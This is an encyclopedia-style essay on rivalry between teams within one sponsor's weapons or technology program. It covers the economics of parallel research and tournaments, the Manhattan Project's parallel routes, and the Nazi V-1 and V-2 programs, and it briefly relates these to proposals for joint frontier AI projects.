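# Rivalry between teams and laboratories within a single weapons or technology program

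## What internal rivalry is and how to tell whether it speeds work

Internal rivalry is competition for resources, credit or adoption between teams that answer to the same sponsor, meaning the government, department or company that pays for them and could in principle choose between them. Governments and companies that want a difficult technology often have more than one team working on it. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force each developed an intermediate-range ballistic missile, with a range of about 2,400 km, although both answered to the same Secretary of Defense. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads, have competed for US government work since that decade. Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023.

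An external race is competition between states or companies that have no common superior able to end it, such as the race to the Moon between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two aircraft manufacturers that build prototypes for the same Air Force contract are separate companies and may compete in other markets, but within that program they are internal rivals because the Air Force pays both and will pick one. If a government began to fund several AI companies and choose among them, part of their external race would become internal rivalry.

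Some proposals for governing AI would do roughly that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which covers the most capable general models, argues that a unified project would let developers who now treat each other as competitors better balance development and safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of the United States and its allies that could cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

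When rivals come under one sponsor, their race may continue inside the program. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) grants that a single project would have no Western competitor, but adds that its own teams might still race. States that give up separate programs for a joint project in order to slow down could therefore face the same pressure between their teams. A well-run rivalry might, however, give them a second opinion on dangerous designs, which a single team could not supply.

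*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize. Each lab's odds of winning depend on when it arrives, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all of them have at stake. The paper compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab. In the baseline, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. That figure falls to 69 percent when full-speed development is less dangerous, and to 44 percent when the effect is averaged over the order in which the causes of racing are removed. The model concerns separate labs, so applying it to teams within one organization is an inference. But if the prize accounts for most of the added risk, a merger that still gives the fastest team the biggest budget, or makes its model the official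 one, keeps much of the contest.

### Four forms of internal rivalry

Rivalry inside an organization is a matter of degree. Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005), in *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, measure it by how much the charters of two or more units overlap. A unit's charter is roughly the territory it is responsible for. Overlap arises in different ways, four of which recur in weapons and technology programs.

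In *planned parallel development*, the sponsor funds two or more approaches to the same goal at the same time, usually in case one fails. The US Air Force, for example, paid for the Titan intercontinental missile while it was still developing the Atlas.

In *a formal contest with a downselect*, several teams work to one requirement, and the sponsor then continues with one or some of them and stops the rest. The term comes from procurement. *1817.7000 Definitions*, a US acquisition rule, defines down-selection as choosing the contractors for later phases of a program from among those who worked on the phase before. Warhead design competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore took this form, as do fly-offs, which compare competing prototypes in flight before the sponsor awards the production contract.

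Turf rivalry between armed services is unplanned. The encyclopedia entry *Rivalry, Interservice* describes services that lobby against each other over roles, missions and shares of the budget. The Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor missiles grew out of such a dispute.

A ruler may tolerate or encourage rivalry among subordinates. Hitler gave his subordinates overlapping duties and contradictory orders, and their competition helped keep power in his hands. Historians call the result polycracy, rule by several overlapping power centers that compete for authority, and disagree about how far Hitler designed it.

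Real programs do not always fit a single category. PwC's *The Case for Competition*, a consultancy paper, describes how the electronics company Samsung gives several labs the same mission, lets the business unit that will buy the technology pick the best proposal, and pays the winners well. This practice is called parallel development, but it ends in a downselect. It is also a tournament in the economist's sense, a contest in which reward depends on rank and not on absolute output. Turf rivalry can also become a formal contest once the sponsor steps in, and a formal contest can become turf rivalry if the sponsor never makes the promised choice.

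### How rivalry could speed work, and how it could slow it

The simplest argument for rivalry is that people work harder when someone else may get there first. Officials also clear obstacles faster when they might otherwise lose a mission to another service. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, cites Michael Armacost's 1969 study of the Thor–Jupiter dispute for the view that competition brought better missiles sooner by reducing bureaucratic obstruction and shifting money away from less important weapons. But a sponsor can also shift money to a single urgent program, so the fair comparison is with one missile program that had the same priority and funds.

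Wood's favorite example is close air support, the use of aircraft to help troops in contact with the enemy. The Army had agreed to leave the fixed-wing part of the job to the Air Force, which promised to fund it properly but put its money into strategic bombing. The Army then developed attack helicopters. Faced with losing the mission, the Air Force produced the A-10, which it has kept in service ever since despite wanting to spend the money elsewhere. Rivalry got the sponsor a weapon that the Air Force would have preferred not to build. It is less clear whether rivalry got the weapon built early, because the two services had first agreed to stay out of each other's way.

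Rivalry can also mean that a program tries more approaches, so if one design fails, another may still work. This protects the program only if the designs differ, because two teams that rely on the same unproven engine will probably be held up by the same problems. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a review of the American weapons laboratories by the body that advises the US government on science, concluded that the innovations of the Cold War competitions showed the value of independent teams using different methods on common problems. That conclusion concerns the quality and variety of designs, not the speed of the work.

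The remaining advantage of rivalry is that teams can check each other's work. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore cannot confirm that a warhead works by exploding it, and each relies on critical review by experts at the other (inter-laboratory peer review). A rival also helps the sponsor, who usually knows less than the teams do. Wood takes this point from the economist Gordon Tullock's *Bureaucracy*. In Tullock's example, if people at each of an organization's ten levels carry out 90 percent of their orders, only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes are carried out at the bottom (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The leader cannot watch everyone, but can compare two agents with the same task. According to Wood, President Roosevelt noticed how thin the American chiefs' staff work was only after he saw their British counterparts'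 plans.

But rivalry also splits resources. Wood acknowledges that some political scientists regard the services' separate nuclear programs as wasteful duplication. Duplication always wastes money, but it slows a program mainly when the program is short of something money cannot quickly buy, such as experienced engineers, a test range or, in AI, compute (the computing power used to train and run models). In *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker (2023) draw the opposite lesson to Wood's. They conclude from the Tomahawk cruise missile that leaders above the services had to push them to work together, both to avoid redundancy and to speed development.

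Rivals may also withhold information. A team that finds an approach does not work has little reason to warn the other team, which then tries it too. The National Academies found a milder version of this problem in the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, a design contest between teams from the two weapons laboratories. Both teams produced innovative designs, but the sponsor's rules gave neither side's experts a chance to criticize the other's ideas before the formal presentation. The study lost value as a result, and it left "deep resentments" at the laboratories.

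Secrecy can easily lead to sabotage, which in government seldom involves physical damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how states with a racing attitude prioritize avoiding anything that slows their own programs and trying to slow their competitors'. Both priorities have counterparts within a single government. In 1949, after the cancellation of the aircraft carrier *United States*, naval officers attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber in Congress and leaked information about its purchase to newspapers. They hoped to recover a mission, and the hearings took up the time of everyone involved.

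Finally, the sponsor may not choose. By definition it has the power to choose in principle, but in practice that power can be much weaker. American service chiefs have expertise that a president cannot easily replace, and they can appeal to Congress, which may approve of what the president would punish. Wood argues for much more competition between the services, but concedes that the existing arrangement may be preferable if the president, Congress and voters do not use what competition reveals to move money from the less efficient service to the better one. A sponsor that never chooses pays for two programs without benefiting from the comparison.

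### Why acceleration is hard to show

No one can observe how the same program would have gone without the rivalry. In the 1950s the Army built Jupiter while the Air Force built Thor, and there is no comparable case from the same circumstances in which only one of them had the job. Participants offer opinions on what would have happened, but most of them belonged to one of the two teams.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, illustrate what a proper measurement requires. They study structural biology, where scientists race to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they name four requirements: discrete, comparable projects, and measures of how closely projects compete, how promising each looked at the start, and how well the work was done. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, meets all four. Hill and Stein find that proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were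 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be the object of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising proteins over two months faster, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to study, which would explain the poor quality without any racing. To test this, Hill and Stein also look at structural genomics groups, federally funded teams that aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about being first. The link between promise and low quality is weaker among these groups, as it should be if competition is the cause. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

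This is some of the best evidence on racing, but there is little of it, and Hill and Stein note that far fewer papers study innovation races empirically than in theory. It does not settle whether internal rivalry speeds work, because the scientists in the study mostly work in separate laboratories, with no common superior who could call off the race. Their rivalry is closer to the external kind. The study still suggests that a race may produce a first result sooner without producing a good one any sooner. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment at around $120,000 a structure, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

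Weapons programs are too few and too different from one another to compare the way researchers can compare projects in the Protein Data Bank. Sponsors also tend to fund a second team when the goal matters most, which is when they provide the most money and attention. Rivalry and speed can therefore appear together because urgency causes both. Competition with other countries makes the effect of internal rivalry harder still to isolate. Germany was fighting a war, and the American missile programs were trying to match Soviet ones, so anyone who credits internal rivalry with a quick result has to explain why the foreign threat alone would not have produced it.

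Scholars of military innovation have the same difficulty. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, describes four established schools, which explain innovation by civil-military relations, politics between services, politics within a service, and culture. The second and third are forms of internal rivalry, but each of the other two can often explain the same weapon. None of the four is primarily a theory of how quickly a weapon arrives.

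### Five questions for any program

Without a controlled comparison, the best available method is to ask the same questions about each program and see whether the answers form a pattern.

1. How long did the program take to produce its first working system? The clock should start when the sponsor commits serious money and stop at a system that does the job, since a first launch or a first demonstration may come long before that.

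2. What did duplication cost? Besides the second team's budget, this includes scarce people and facilities, less whatever the winner or a later program took over from the loser.

3. How did information flow between the rivals? Teams can share test results and components while competing on design, or they can hide everything until the day of judgment. Two programs with the same budget and the same number of teams may differ most on this point.

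4. Who chose between the rivals, and when? An early choice saves money but rests on thin evidence. A late one rests on more evidence, and by then each team has usually gathered allies who will resist it. In some programs nobody chose at all, or the choice came from outside, through a defeat or a budget cut.

5. What was the external race doing at the time? A foreign lead can explain both the haste and the willingness to pay twice. Consolidation at home can also change the race abroad: Forethought points out that merging Western AI projects would pool their compute but add bureaucracy, and might prompt China to speed up too. The most informative programs would be those where external pressure rose or fell while the internal rivalry stayed as it was, or where a sponsor ended the rivalry and the pressure from outside continued.

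## The economics of parallel research and internal tournaments

Whether a second team brings a result sooner depends on how uncertain the work is, how much early tests cost, how far the two teams' approaches differ, and what each team does once it knows it has a rival. Economists use the theory of parallel research to study the technical uncertainty and tournament theory to study the teams' responses to rivalry.

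### Nelson's case for starting several projects

The theory of parallel research owes much to RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Richard Nelson, an economist there, asked how many competing projects the Air Force should run. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel work makes most sense when the sponsor wants a large technical advance, does not know which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the full system's cost. The sponsor should pay several teams through the cheap early stages, then use what it learns to choose among them.

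Nelson applied the idea to a new fighter aircraft in a 1961 article. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, a revision of a 2007 paper, goes through the arithmetic. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is good or poor, and each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one $100 million and 50 months. Even a poor design eventually works, so only cost and time are uncertain.

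In Nelson's example, each prototype costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of being a good design. The Air Force then spends another $50 million if it has a good design, or $100 million if it has only a poor one. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype raises the chance of at least one good design to 64 percent, which lowers the expected cost to $88 million, even after paying for the extra prototype, and the expected time to 50.8 months. Each prototype beyond the second still saves time but raises the expected cost. Nelson supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three the best number.

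| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The last row of the table comes from Scherer, who objected that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single one. A sponsor could instead build one prototype, test it, and build another only if the first was poor. This strategy is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest, so it beats two parallel prototypes only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

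Scherer also objected to putting a fixed price on each month of delay. A sponsor that finishes late loses whatever the system would have been worth during the delay, so the number of parallel projects should grow with the value of the result. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If the sponsor must run every trial in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. If it can spread them over up to four years and stop at the first success, it should plan for as many as 264, which raises the chance of success to 93 percent but also raises the expected development time from 1 year to 1.92 years. Most of the gain in profit comes from allowing a second round.

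Scherer recalls a meeting in the early 1960s at which General Bernard Schriever insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Schriever headed the Air Force's ballistic missile program, which funded both Atlas and Titan. Scherer thought he had overhead in mind, which a slow program has to pay for longer.

Nelson's advice works only if early tests reveal which design is better. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, examined this using about fifty RAND case studies, most of them military. Initial plans were a poor guide, since only three of 24 weapon projects begun after the Second World War ended up with the engine chosen at the start. Serious problems could still appear in a jet engine after the developer had spent $150 million, but testing a preliminary model, for perhaps $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study.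 By the time a developer had spent a third to a half of the money, it was usually clear which engines would be good.

The cases were not a random sample, and Klein regretted not having more. They suggest that the strategy suits some technologies better than others. Preliminary tests of a missile guidance system cost little compared with the whole development, while those of a large solid-fuel engine cost much more. Reliability, which Klein considered among the hardest things to predict, often became clear only late, so a sponsor that chooses on early performance may pick a design that later proves unreliable. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes the alternative of continuing the approaches until a clear choice is possible, which means paying for them for longer.

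### How much each extra team adds

Suppose each team has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* teams fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 30 percent, the chance of at least one success is 30 percent with one team, 51 percent with two and 66 percent with three. Each team adds less than the one before it, because it matters only when all the others have failed.

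The same logic applies to time. If every team will succeed, and each is equally likely to finish at any moment between year 4 and year 8, the expected finish of the fastest team is 4 + 4/(*n* + 1) years, which is 6 years for one team, 5.3 for two and 5 for three. The second team saves eight months and the third saves four. Adding more teams cannot bring the finish before year 4. These figures also assume that every team gets as much money and talent as a single team would have had.

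Teams under one sponsor often depend on the same things. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a shared obstacle, such as a material that nobody can make, defeats every approach, and that each team otherwise has a 50 percent chance of success. A single team then has a 30 percent chance overall, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Extra teams help less than they would if each team's 30 percent chance were independent, and no number of teams can raise the chance of success above 60 percent.

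| Number of teams | Chance of success, independent teams | Chance of success, 40% risk of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

A shared bottleneck also reduces the time a second team saves. If no team in the earlier example can finish before a shared engine arrives at the end of year 6, the expected finish is 6.5 years with one team and about 6.2 with two. The second team then saves four months instead of eight, and the sponsor would do better to pay for a second engine than for a second team.

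Parallel research can be more likely to succeed when the failure of one approach raises the odds of the others than when the approaches are independent. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that in basic research there is occasionally only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If exactly one of three equally plausible approaches will work, funding all three guarantees success. If each approach instead had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one would succeed only about 70 percent of the time.

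### Why rivals choose approaches that are too similar

Dasgupta and Maskin mainly study how competing research teams choose what to work on. They assume that the winner takes the whole reward, as in a race for a patent or for scientific credit. Each team cares strongly about being the one that succeeds, while a sponsor cares only that some team does.

In a simple example, two teams compete for a prize, which they split if both succeed. The popular approach has a 50 percent chance of working, and if both teams use it they succeed or fail together. An unusual approach has an independent 30 percent chance. If both teams take the popular approach, the sponsor has a 50 percent chance of a result and each team can expect a quarter of the prize. If one team switches to the unusual approach, the sponsor's chance rises to 65 percent, but the team that switches can expect only 22.5 percent of the prize,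 while its rival can expect 42.5 percent. Neither team therefore has a reason to switch, although the sponsor would benefit if one did.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove this result for a wide class of cases. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that the rival will succeed where it fails, which benefits society but not the team. Dasgupta and Maskin also find that fear of losing leads teams to spend more on speed than is efficient, and in many cases to take too much risk. Competition may therefore deliver a result sooner and still be a poor use of the money. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a simple model with a similar conclusion: uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms may duplicate too much.

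These models describe separate firms and laboratories. A sponsor of internal rivals can counter the tendency to pursue the same approach in ways a market can't, by assigning each team a different approach or guaranteeing a budget to the less popular one. But it can also make that tendency worse. Scherer warns that parallel trials run by a single organization may not be independent, because the organization may favor certain broad technical approaches. Teams that answer to one sponsor also often hire from the same places and have to satisfy the same reviewers, so a second team may add much less than an independent one would.

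### Splitting a fixed budget

So far, each new team has brought its own money. If the sponsor's budget is fixed, adding a second team leaves less for the first. Suppose a team's success rate, meaning its chance of reaching the goal in any given month if it has not already done so, grows as its budget to the power *a*. If *n* teams share a budget *B* equally, each has a rate proportional to (*B*/*n*)ᵃ. Their combined rate is proportional to *n* × (*B*/*n*)ᵃ = *n*¹⁻ᵃ × *B*ᵃ, which is *n*¹⁻ᵃ times the rate of a single team with the whole budget.

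Splitting a team into two equal halves shortens the expected time to success when *a* is below 1, lengthens it when *a* is above 1, and makes no difference when *a* is exactly 1. If *a* is 0.5, the two half-size teams have a combined rate 1.41 times that of the full-size team, and the expected time falls by 29 percent. If *a* is 1.5, the combined rate is 0.71 times that of the full-size team, and the expected time rises by 41 percent.

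The teams' rates can be added only if their successes are independent. If both teams depend on the same uncertain component, their combined rate is lower than the sum, and *a* has to be well below 1 before splitting is worthwhile. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise argue that parallel research need not be wasteful unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefit of diversification.

Neither they nor Scherer estimate *a*, which probably changes over the life of a program. Scherer observes that adding talent to a project brings diminishing returns, which suggests that *a* is below 1 early on. Twenty more engineers may contribute little to one paper design but could produce a second. Later the work may need a factory, a test range or a very large computer, and splitting the budget could leave two half-built factories that produce nothing. This is another reason for Nelson's advice to run several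 projects at first and concentrate afterwards. The risk is that a sponsor splits the budget in the cheap early phase and then fails to reunite it. The same question arose at Google, where Google Brain and DeepMind divided the company's compute.

The value of parallel research also depends on what the teams tell each other. Scherer's earlier work found that the case for running projects in sequence is stronger when finished projects yield lessons for later ones, and the case for running them in parallel is stronger when they can learn from each other along the way. Rival teams that hide their results lose this benefit of parallel work but still pay for the duplication.

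### The Manhattan Project's parallel routes

The American atomic bomb program of the Second World War is probably the most famous example of parallel development. The hardest part was producing enough fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. According to Scherer, US defense authorities at first backed five ways of making it, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Four continued into production.

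Scherer notes that the five methods changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and the centrifuge, which spins it, seemed the most promising. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation, which uses magnetic fields to sort atoms by weight. A sponsor that had funded only the centrifuge in December 1941 would have lost most of a year.

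If each of the five methods had an independent 30 percent chance of working in time, there was an 83 percent chance that at least one would. The real chances were not fully independent, because all five methods served the same weapon and would have been useless if an explosive chain reaction had turned out to be impossible.

The program also hedged on the design of the bomb. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, and an implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of it. Los Alamos at first hoped to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, so a plutonium gun bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the material had reacted. A small group was already studying implosion, and the laboratory reorganized around that work. This approach was close to what Nelson later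 recommended, since the early work on implosion cost little and kept the plutonium route open after the plutonium gun was ruled out.

Having two routes to the bomb did little to advance the date of the first weapon. The plutonium device was tested on July 16, 1945, and the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima about three weeks later, on August 6. The second route served as insurance, because in 1942 nobody could have known that either would be ready by then. A single route with all the scientists and materials might have finished earlier, but the sponsor might also have chosen the centrifuge, which the project abandoned.

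The Manhattan Project is better evidence for parallel development than for rivalry. One authority controlled the money and materials and could move both as results came in. It could also combine methods, as it did with the uranium plants, whereas a contest would have required it to choose one.

### Tournaments and the incentive to work harder

Parallel research can help even if the teams ignore one another, whereas a tournament is supposed to help by making them work harder. In the standard model of a tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out in 1981, two workers compete for a promotion. Each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck. The employer sees only the output, and pays a high wage to whoever produces more and a low wage to the other.

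Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the resulting gain in expected pay. In equilibrium this means that

marginal cost of effort = (winner's pay − loser's pay) × *g*(0),

where *g*(0) measures how likely it is that the two workers' luck is almost equal, so that a little more effort would decide the contest. A bigger prize gap raises effort. More luck lowers it, because a close finish becomes less likely. If the cost of effort rises with its square, doubling the prize gap doubles effort, and doubling the spread of luck halves it.

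An employer that ranks two workers against each other can reward effort without knowing how hard the job is, because a job that turns out to be harder than expected for both does not change the ranking. This conflicts with parallel research, which insures best against failure when teams do different things, whereas ranking is most informative when they do nearly the same thing under the same conditions. If one team takes a long shot and the other takes the safe route, the result may reflect the approaches more than the teams.

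A team can also win by making its rival do worse. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989) argues that when workers are rewarded by comparison with each other, a smaller pay gap reduces uncooperative behavior that harms the firm. *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey 1993) models this argument with workers who each divide their effort between their own job and helping a colleague who is also a rival. Each receives a share of their joint output, and one wins a promotion.

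In the simplest version, where the employer cannot tell who helped whom and helping does not interfere with the worker's own job, own effort equals the share plus the prize, and help equals the share minus the prize. With a share worth 3 and a prize worth 2, each worker puts 5 units into their own job and 1 into helping. If the employer raises the prize to 3, own effort rises to 6 and help disappears. Total output stays the same because the bigger prize only moves effort from helping to competing. Prizes work better in the model when the employer can see help and credit it to the right person.

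Drago and Garvey tested the model with a 1988 survey of 839 employees at 23 Australian workplaces. They used a question about whether colleagues refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, so that they did not have to rely on people's accounts of their own helpfulness. Of the 723 respondents in the main analysis, 405 answered "never" and 63 answered "frequently" or "very frequently". Workers were less likely to help one another where promotion incentives were strong, and closer monitoring of help reduced the effect. Most respondents worked in manufacturing, and a survey taken at one time cannot show what would happen if one employer changed its prizes. Still, refusing to lend a machine is close to what a laboratory does when it keeps a rival off its test equipment.

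A laboratory experiment gives firmer evidence of cause. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) reports that participants in repeated contests both worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the pay gap was wider. They did less harm when the experimenters called it "sabotage". Sabotage could also fall when the person setting the prizes and the competitors communicated and agreed on flatter prizes and higher output. A sponsor that measures only effort may therefore overestimate the benefit of wider pay gaps.

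### How many competitors to admit

In theory, a research sponsor usually does better to limit entry than to hold an open competition. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that research is hard to contract for because the sponsor cannot see how hard researchers work and a court cannot verify the quality of what they produce. A fixed prize for the best result avoids both problems. Taylor finds that the sponsor should still limit entry, because each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises.

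In a simple contest where a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort, each of *n* teams spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the value of the prize in equilibrium. A team without a rival spends nothing, since it wins anyway. Two teams spend 25 percent each, three spend 22 percent and ten spend 9 percent. Total spending rises from 50 percent with two teams to 90 percent with ten, but a sponsor that will use only the best result gains little from the extra spending. In some models, the ideal number of contestants is two.

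That advice leaves out the benefit of trying more approaches. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured the two effects together, using 9,661 contests on 645 problems from TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder often ran several contests on the same problem at once with different numbers of competitors, so the researchers could compare groups of different sizes doing identical work. They could also see every contestant's score and skill level, while most studies of contests have data only on the winner.

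Adding competitors lowered scores across the whole distribution, as the theory of effort predicts. The best score fell less than the rest, because more entrants meant more chances of an exceptional solution. The two effects were of similar size, and which was larger depended on the problem. On problems that drew on one field and had an established method, the loss of effort was larger, so extra competitors made the result worse. Extra competitors improved the best solution on problems that combined several fields, where the right approach was less clear. Uncertainty also reduced the loss of effort, perhaps because weaker contestants still had a chance of winning.

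In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests. Contestants were randomly assigned to groups, so better programmers choosing smaller groups cannot explain the results. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

The results partly support contests between a few strong teams on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and sponsors of weapons programs like to describe their own contests this way. The results support rivalry less once the approach is settled and the remaining work is mostly engineering. But programmers in an online contest don't share a test range or have to defend a budget the following year. They also have no allies in a legislature, so a loser cannot keep the contest going after the result.

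## Nazi Germany's rival weapons programs

Weapons teams in Nazi Germany seldom lost a contest outright, because most had a patron strong enough to keep them going. The Army and the air force (the Luftwaffe) each developed a long-range missile. Two groups of physicists built experimental nuclear reactors to different designs while drawing on the same small stocks of uranium and heavy water. Hitler could have stopped any of these teams. The evidence on whether this infighting crippled German weapons work differs a good deal from one program to the next, though popular histories often conclude that it did.

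### Polycracy

The exiled German lawyer Franz Neumann laid out the idea behind polycracy in his 1942 book *Behemoth*. As Hachtmann (2018) recounts in *Polykratie*, Neumann saw the Nazi movement, industry, the armed forces and the civil service as four blocs in the Nazi state. Each had its own legislative, administrative and judicial powers, and they settled policy through informal bargains. The historian Peter Hüttenberger gave the term its current meaning in 1976. He stressed that the rival power centers had no constitution they all accepted, so their positions shifted with their relative strength.

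Some historians doubt that overlapping institutions were peculiar to the Nazis. Michael Burleigh argues that they are a feature of modern industrial societies in general. Hachtmann agrees that the democratic Weimar Republic had them too, but points out that the Nazi state divided authority to an extent not seen before. Weimar governments also appointed special commissioners, usually with a defined task and a time limit. Hitler's commissioners reported directly to him, and their powers tended to grow.

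Historians also disagree about Hitler's part in this confusion. Karl Dietrich Bracher saw it as a strategy of divide and rule, while Martin Broszat thought Hitler was unwilling or unable to settle how the party and the state should relate to each other. The weapons programs fit Broszat's view slightly better. Neufeld (1993), in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, writes that Hitler avoided choosing between contending parties whenever possible. But a ruler who wanted to keep his subordinates divided would often have behaved the same way.

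In July 1940 Hermann Göring, who ran both the Luftwaffe and the economic plan, set up two priority levels for rationing labor and materials. The services put so many contracts in the upper level that officials split it in two and then added a "special level S" above it. When that also filled up, they added a "special level SS", which was unrelated to Himmler's organization. By February 1941 the levels below these two had become meaningless. Officials kept adding higher levels because that was easier than telling any service that its project mattered less.

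### The Army's rocket

The Army began work on rockets around 1930. Its artillery officers wanted to outdo the Paris Gun, which had shelled Paris from 125 km away in 1918. In 1932 they recruited Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student. The Luftwaffe was at first an ally, and the two services founded the research center at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, which opened in 1937. The Army's main project there was the A-4, a ballistic missile that burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and had to carry a one-ton warhead 270 km. Nazi propagandists later renamed it the V-2, for *Vergeltung* (vengeance).

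After the war, German generals blamed Hitler for holding up the new weapons, and according to Smithsonian Magazine (2020) their memoirs encouraged the belief that the missiles had come "too late". Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the rocket program, told a similar story. Neufeld checked it against the archives and found that in November 1939 Hitler had cut the program's steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month. The cut mainly slowed construction of a factory, to which Hitler reasonably objected because the missile it was meant to produce had never flown.

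Neufeld found only three occasions, all in 1940, when low priority seriously interfered with contracts for crucial parts. That year the head of guidance still reported that his division had met its goals in almost every area. Neufeld estimates that the fight for priority delayed the missile by a few months at most, and that having too many projects at the top priority level may have added a few more. Technical problems caused longer delays. The first two launches failed in the summer of 1942, and the third missile flew 190 km on October 3. In the winter of 1943–44 missiles were still breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere.

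The disorder also protected the rocket. In September 1939 the Army's commander gave it urgent status without asking Hitler. When Göring's priority list left it out the following July, officials restored it under the heading "munitions in short supply". In September 1941 the armaments minister, Fritz Todt, threatened to recommend stopping construction at Peenemünde, apparently unaware that Hitler had endorsed the project three weeks earlier. Neufeld concludes that the confusion helped the program survive as much as it hindered it. A better-organized regime might have had the V-2 a few months sooner, or might have cancelled it.

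Competition for resources also encouraged promises that the engineers could not keep. In return for urgent status in 1939, the program promised to have the missile ready by September 1941 rather than 1943. Under this pressure, the engineers settled for an interim engine design with eighteen small injectors instead of one large one. To help the program compete for resources, Dornberger also kept warning of a missile race with other countries, above all the United States. He had no intelligence to support this, and no such race existed.

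### The Luftwaffe's flying bomb

By 1941 the Army was presenting its rocket as a substitute for bombers over England. In March 1942 the Luftwaffe asked for a study of the missile's worth, but Hitler refused. That spring the Luftwaffe began its own long-range weapon, the Fieseler Fi 103, later called the V-1. It was a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine that ran on low-grade gasoline. Neufeld writes that the Luftwaffe was annoyed that the Army "was beginning to fly". The engine maker Argus had proposed a pilotless bomb in 1939, but the Luftwaffe had turned it down.

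Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942 after Todt's death, set up a commission to compare the rocket and the flying bomb. Its members watched a trial at Peenemünde on May 26, 1943. According to the website Back to Normandy, the rocket flew perfectly and the flying bomb crashed after a mile or two. The commission still decided to continue both programs, which Neufeld calls a "non-decision" typical of compromises in the Third Reich.

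Neufeld suspects that the commission existed partly to protect Speer from criticism, because Speer had already told Dornberger that the flying bomb was no threat to the V-2 program. A week after the trial, Speer gave the V-2 program the top priority rating. Still, if the commission had chosen based on the trial results, it would probably have dropped the flying bomb, which reached the front before the V-2.

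| | V-1 (Fi 103) | V-2 (A-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Luftwaffe | Army, later the SS |
| Start of the project | Spring 1942 | 1936 |
| First use | June 13, 1944, against London | September 8, 1944, against Paris and London |
| Warhead | About 850 kg | About 1,000 kg |
| Approximate unit cost | 5,000 Reichsmarks | 50,000 to 100,000 Reichsmarks |
| Number launched | More than 20,000 | About 3,000 |

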